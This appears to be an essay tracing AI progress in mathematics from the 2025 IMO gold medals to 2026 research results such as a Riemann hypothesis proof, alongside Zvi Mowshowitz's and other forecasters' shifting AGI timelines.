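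When Google first released Deep Think to the public in August 2025, Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that it was a faster version of the model that had won gold, and that it would have earned only bronze. TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date* gives its score on the 2025 IMO as 60.7%, or between 25 and 26 points. The public version also improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro outside mathematics, scoring 34.8% to the older model's 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

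Harder problems separated these systems much more clearly than the IMO had. Luong and colleagues tested them on 400 short-answer problems and 60 that required proofs. Human experts marked the proofs.

| System | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's procedure | – | 69.5% | 24.8% |
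| Deep Think, public version | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Deep Think, gold medal version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The gold medal model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 12 percentage points on short answers and 48 on advanced proofs. This suggests, as Mowshowitz suspected, that Google had made real progress on mathematics that is hard to mark. It also supports Burnham's complaint about the contest. Huang and Yang's procedure solved the same five IMO problems as the gold medal model but did far worse on the advanced proofs. This may be partly because they ran it repeatedly on each IMO problem to get a correct solution. They did not report its success rate.

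Google's researchers designed this test and used it while developing the model, which may have helped its score. But the model got 61.1% on the 18 advanced problems that former IMO medallists had written for the test, compared with 17.5% for Huang and Yang's procedure. Google's researchers did not test OpenAI's experimental model.

### Programming contests and later products

Marcus had argued that, without technical details, there was little reason to assume that either company's methods would work on other kinds of problem. In August, OpenAI offered some evidence that its methods did. It entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary school students, and came sixth when ranked with the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*, the entry combined several general-purpose models. Brown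 said the best of them was the IMO model, which OpenAI had used without modification.

In September, OpenAI solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university students. Willison reported that GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 of them, and an experimental reasoning model solved the last and hardest. An advanced version of Deep Think solved 10. OpenAI later confirmed that its models could run their code during the contest, which they could not do at the IMO.

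The IOI result is good evidence that the IMO model was not just a mathematics system. It is much weaker evidence about hard-to-verify tasks, since a computer can mark a contest program by running it on test cases. OpenAI's entry could also make up to 50 submissions at the IOI, whereas the IMO model had one chance to submit a complete proof.

A better test would be whether the same training improved a model's essays, advice or research plans. Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had already used its techniques in other systems or planned to, and Hsu hoped they would improve ChatGPT and the company's agents. Tworek expected the breakthrough to reach a later model than GPT-5, probably around the end of 2025. But a new model usually differs from the last one in many ways, so if it writes better essays, outsiders can't tell whether the IMO method is responsible unless OpenAI publishes a comparison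 with and without it.

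## How did the results bear on his timelines, and has later mathematics borne him out?

In his July 2025 post, Mowshowitz quoted a record of how the median forecast for the first AI gold medal had moved earlier over the years. It was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, and 2026 in July 2024. The gold came in 2025, one year earlier than the 2024 forecast and 18 years earlier than the 2021 forecast.

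According to prediction markets, a gold in 2025 was still unlikely. Samin, who in 2023 had put the chance of a gold by 2027 above 70%, thought the markets' estimates had been far too low. In 2021, Wei, then a doctoral student, forecast that AI would score 30% on the MATH problems by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### The Christiano and Yudkowsky forecasts

Mowshowitz also returned to forecasts from February 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The two disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. Each estimated the probability that an AI would be able to win gold under contest conditions at an IMO between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also thought there was less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve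 the hardest problem under the same conditions.

Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", a factor of two, if he won. Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. A single forecast of an unlikely event can't settle much, and Christiano said he would have preferred a larger set of bets.

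He had also written down how a gold would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, which also doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid acceleration in AI progress, might rise from 30% to 50%. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his probabilities would rise by less.

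That describes 2025 quite well, since both models won gold and neither solved P6. AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem of 2024, but DeepMind's systems exceeded the contest's time limits that year. Mowshowitz accepted that the outcome was not clear-cut. He pointed out that many people had already gone far beyond Christiano's 40% for 2040, and some now gave 40% for dates like 2029.

### From 100 minutes to a year

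Wei's benchmarks had gone in three tenfold steps from 0.1 minutes of expert time to 100 minutes at the IMO. If that growth continued, AI would eventually be able to do tasks that take people months. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, urged caution about this extrapolation because IMO contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. One of his own recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. He listed possible obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought AI would probably overcome many or all of them during his career, but he answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

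Buzzard's doubt was about the kind of work, not how long it takes. When he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. IMO problems need only school techniques, and he considered it an open question whether machines would go on to help with problems that require a deep understanding of modern research.

Mowshowitz called Litt's points "entirely fair", but asked why anyone would expect the growth to stop at 100 minutes. He also thought later tenfold steps might be easier than earlier ones, because someone who can complete a million-minute project already knows how to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes, and may need little more than extra time to complete a billion-minute one.

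A working year of 2,000 hours is 120,000 minutes, or 1,200 times the length of an IMO problem, which is about three tenfold steps or just over ten doublings. When Nathan Labenz interviewed Mowshowitz that autumn for The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he mentioned that the length of task AI can do might double every seven months or every four. Here is when each rate would reach longer tasks, starting from 100 minutes in July 2025.

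| Length of task | Working time | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 17 hours | 3.3 | 2026 | 2027 |
| 10,000 minutes | 4 weeks | 6.6 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 120,000 minutes | 1 year | 10.2 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 1,000,000 minutes | 8 years | 13.3 | 2029 | 2033 |

If Mowshowitz was right that the later steps are easier, these dates are too late. But the scale leaves out a lot. Contestants have the same average time for P3 and P6, yet the models solved P3 and got nothing on P6. Mowshowitz also said in the interview that contestants know the organisers have set a problem with a short solution that uses a limited set of tools, so they only have to search among solutions of that kind. Nobody can promise that an open problem has such a solution.

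### Why his timelines lengthened in 2025

A few months after the post that had left him "more freaked out", Mowshowitz told Labenz that his timelines had lengthened modestly. This was despite the IMO golds and the release of GPT-5, both of which he considered on trend.

He said this was because the shortest timelines had depended on the chance of a sudden large jump. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough in the next few months will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most work, within two years. They think there is an 80% chance of ordinary progress, which would take ten years. Their average estimate is 8.4 years. If the months pass without a breakthrough, the estimate rises to nearly ten years, even though they had thought this outcome the most likely.

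Mowshowitz said the chance of AGI in 2025 had fallen by a factor of ten or more in four months. He said the chances for 2026 and 2027 had also fallen considerably, but the chance for 2030 only a little. He took the release of GPT-5 as evidence that OpenAI was not about to release a much stronger model.

He was also less impressed by the golds than he had been in July. Only P6 had been hard by the contest's usual standard, and neither company would have won gold if the threshold had been one point higher. He thought anyone who had been following the field could "basically shrug this off", though someone arriving from 2020 should still be astonished.

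Some of this agrees with the July post, but his alarm then had come from general-purpose models writing proofs in prose. Labenz raised this point and suggested that success on proofs, which are hard to verify, should make people more confident that the training would generalise. Mowshowitz replied that AI had solved IMO problems before, citing AlphaGeometry. When Labenz pointed out that AlphaGeometry had a symbolic component, Mowshowitz said the result was still on track, and disputed that such proofs are so hard to verify. When he had practised with future members of the American IMO team, he had mostly failed to solve the problems, but could very often confirm that a proof they showed him was correct. He was "pretty sure" that the models that failed on P6 could have told a correct proof from an incorrect one. He also thought contest proofs were very different from PhD-level ones because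 they use a small set of school techniques.

If he was right, the gold medals were weaker evidence than they seemed in July that the training would carry over to work that is truly hard to check.

He found another reason for caution in a programming contest where an OpenAI model came second. After reading the winner's account, he said the model found a very good solution almost immediately but was poor at improving it. He thought it would probably have placed lower in a longer contest. This was evidence that the model did worse relative to people as the work went on, which is a problem for the argument that a model able to do short tasks should easily progress to long ones.

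### Mathematics in 2026

The growth continued past 100 minutes. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about a problem he posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew of arrangements that do slightly better, and he conjectured that none could do much better.

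Litt's reaction is useful because he had been careful ten months earlier. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that he called the model's solution the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself". That summer, InternetUA reported that AI had scored full marks at the IMO for the first time, only a year after failing on the hardest problem.

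By September, an OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. It had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems. Reece (2026), a blogger, quoted the company as saying that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, counted 722 papers. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The most useful figures are those of Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*:

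- OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it reported results on about 9% of them.
- The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted, and solved special cases of another 27%.
- Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October.
- Only 21% were counterexamples. Most of the rest proved or disproved general statements.
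- Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at between $100 and $1,000.

The last figure supports Mowshowitz's guess about longer problems. The IMO model had also worked for hours, so moving from contest problems to research problems does not seem to have required thousands of times more thinking. But the later model produced no result on nine problems out of ten. Its successes show that it could solve many open problems, though they are weaker evidence that it could complete any particular year-long project.

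Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had not described its procedure. He said the system might be a step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with "no generality whatsoever". He had also asked about the failure rate, and the number of problems attempted answers that part of his complaint. His doubt about generality still stands, because mathematical proofs that a computer can check are unusually convenient to train on.

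The October results answer Buzzard's question about whether AI could get from school techniques to research mathematics, but whether it helps mathematicians is a slightly different question. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical uses for the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do a lot with them. He hoped people would stay at the centre of that work.

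Mowshowitz followed the results in his weekly posts. *AI #192*, published on 29 October 2026, has a section called "New Math" on what he described as three more big breakthroughs from OpenAI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Sixteen months earlier, Litt had used it as his example of something not clearly on the horizon. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given size. The Lean community confirmed the proof on 21 November, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026).

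Claude had help from Alpöge, a mathematician, who wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November, so the last part of the work took about six weeks.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the proof with earlier forecasts. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus had projected a resolution in 2035, and as recently as July it had projected one in the 2040s. He allowed that many forecasters don't update continuously, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. He also included Claude's own forecast, which had given a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Forecasters had been similarly slow about the IMO.

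The proof also came much sooner than a simple reading of the time horizon argument would suggest. Doubling every four months from 100 minutes in July 2025 gives about 27 hours by November 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis would take a person far longer than that. Either AI's time horizon in mathematics grew far faster than the trend, or the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard a problem is for AI. It's difficult to tell which, because nobody knows how long an unaided mathematician would have taken. Mowshowitz was right that there was no barrier just beyond contest problems, but the result doesn't confirm the scale he used to argue it.

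After the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought the earlier 5% had been too low. He considered the market's 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 too high and its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

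### His timelines in November 2026

Mowshowitz had already set out much shorter timelines before he wrote about the Riemann proof, and the main evidence he discussed was about AI research rather than mathematics. On 5 November, in *AI #193* (2026), he reported that Anthropic had warned investors that AI might soon be dramatically accelerating progress, by the company's own definition. The same day METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

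Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the estimate covers one company, its range is wide, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that he had made only minor updates in response to the report, because he had "already made major ones". He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for some time, and that people who found the report shocking should have listened earlier.

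Mathematics supports short timelines less directly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI's progress in fields with checkable results had changed his mind about AI research. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expected it by 2030. In a comment that Mowshowitz placed near the top of his Riemann post, Yudkowsky similarly argued that methods that make AI very good at anything people can test should also make it better at building AI.

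The analogy is plausible, because a computer can measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to train or better at a benchmark. But a training experiment can cost far more than checking a proof, and a better benchmark score doesn't always mean a better model. A completed Lean proof has neither problem. Mathematics is therefore a reason to expect AI research to speed up, while METR tried to measure whether that had already happened.

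Other forecasters changed their timelines more than Mowshowitz did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They consider AI to have reached this level, roughly, when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

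Mowshowitz thought they had moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), published on 18 November, he put the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slowed development and nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, he would be surprised but not shocked. This estimate reversed much of what he had told Labenz about 2027 a year earlier, although his lower chances for 2025 and 2026 had held up well.

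The next day, in *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that if trends continued and nobody slowed down, superintelligent AI researchers, or even AIs capable of all remote work, might arrive within a year, though "we also might not" see them. He had told readers the day before that a plan was no good if it needed superintelligence to arrive after 2027 or if it failed when superintelligence took longer.
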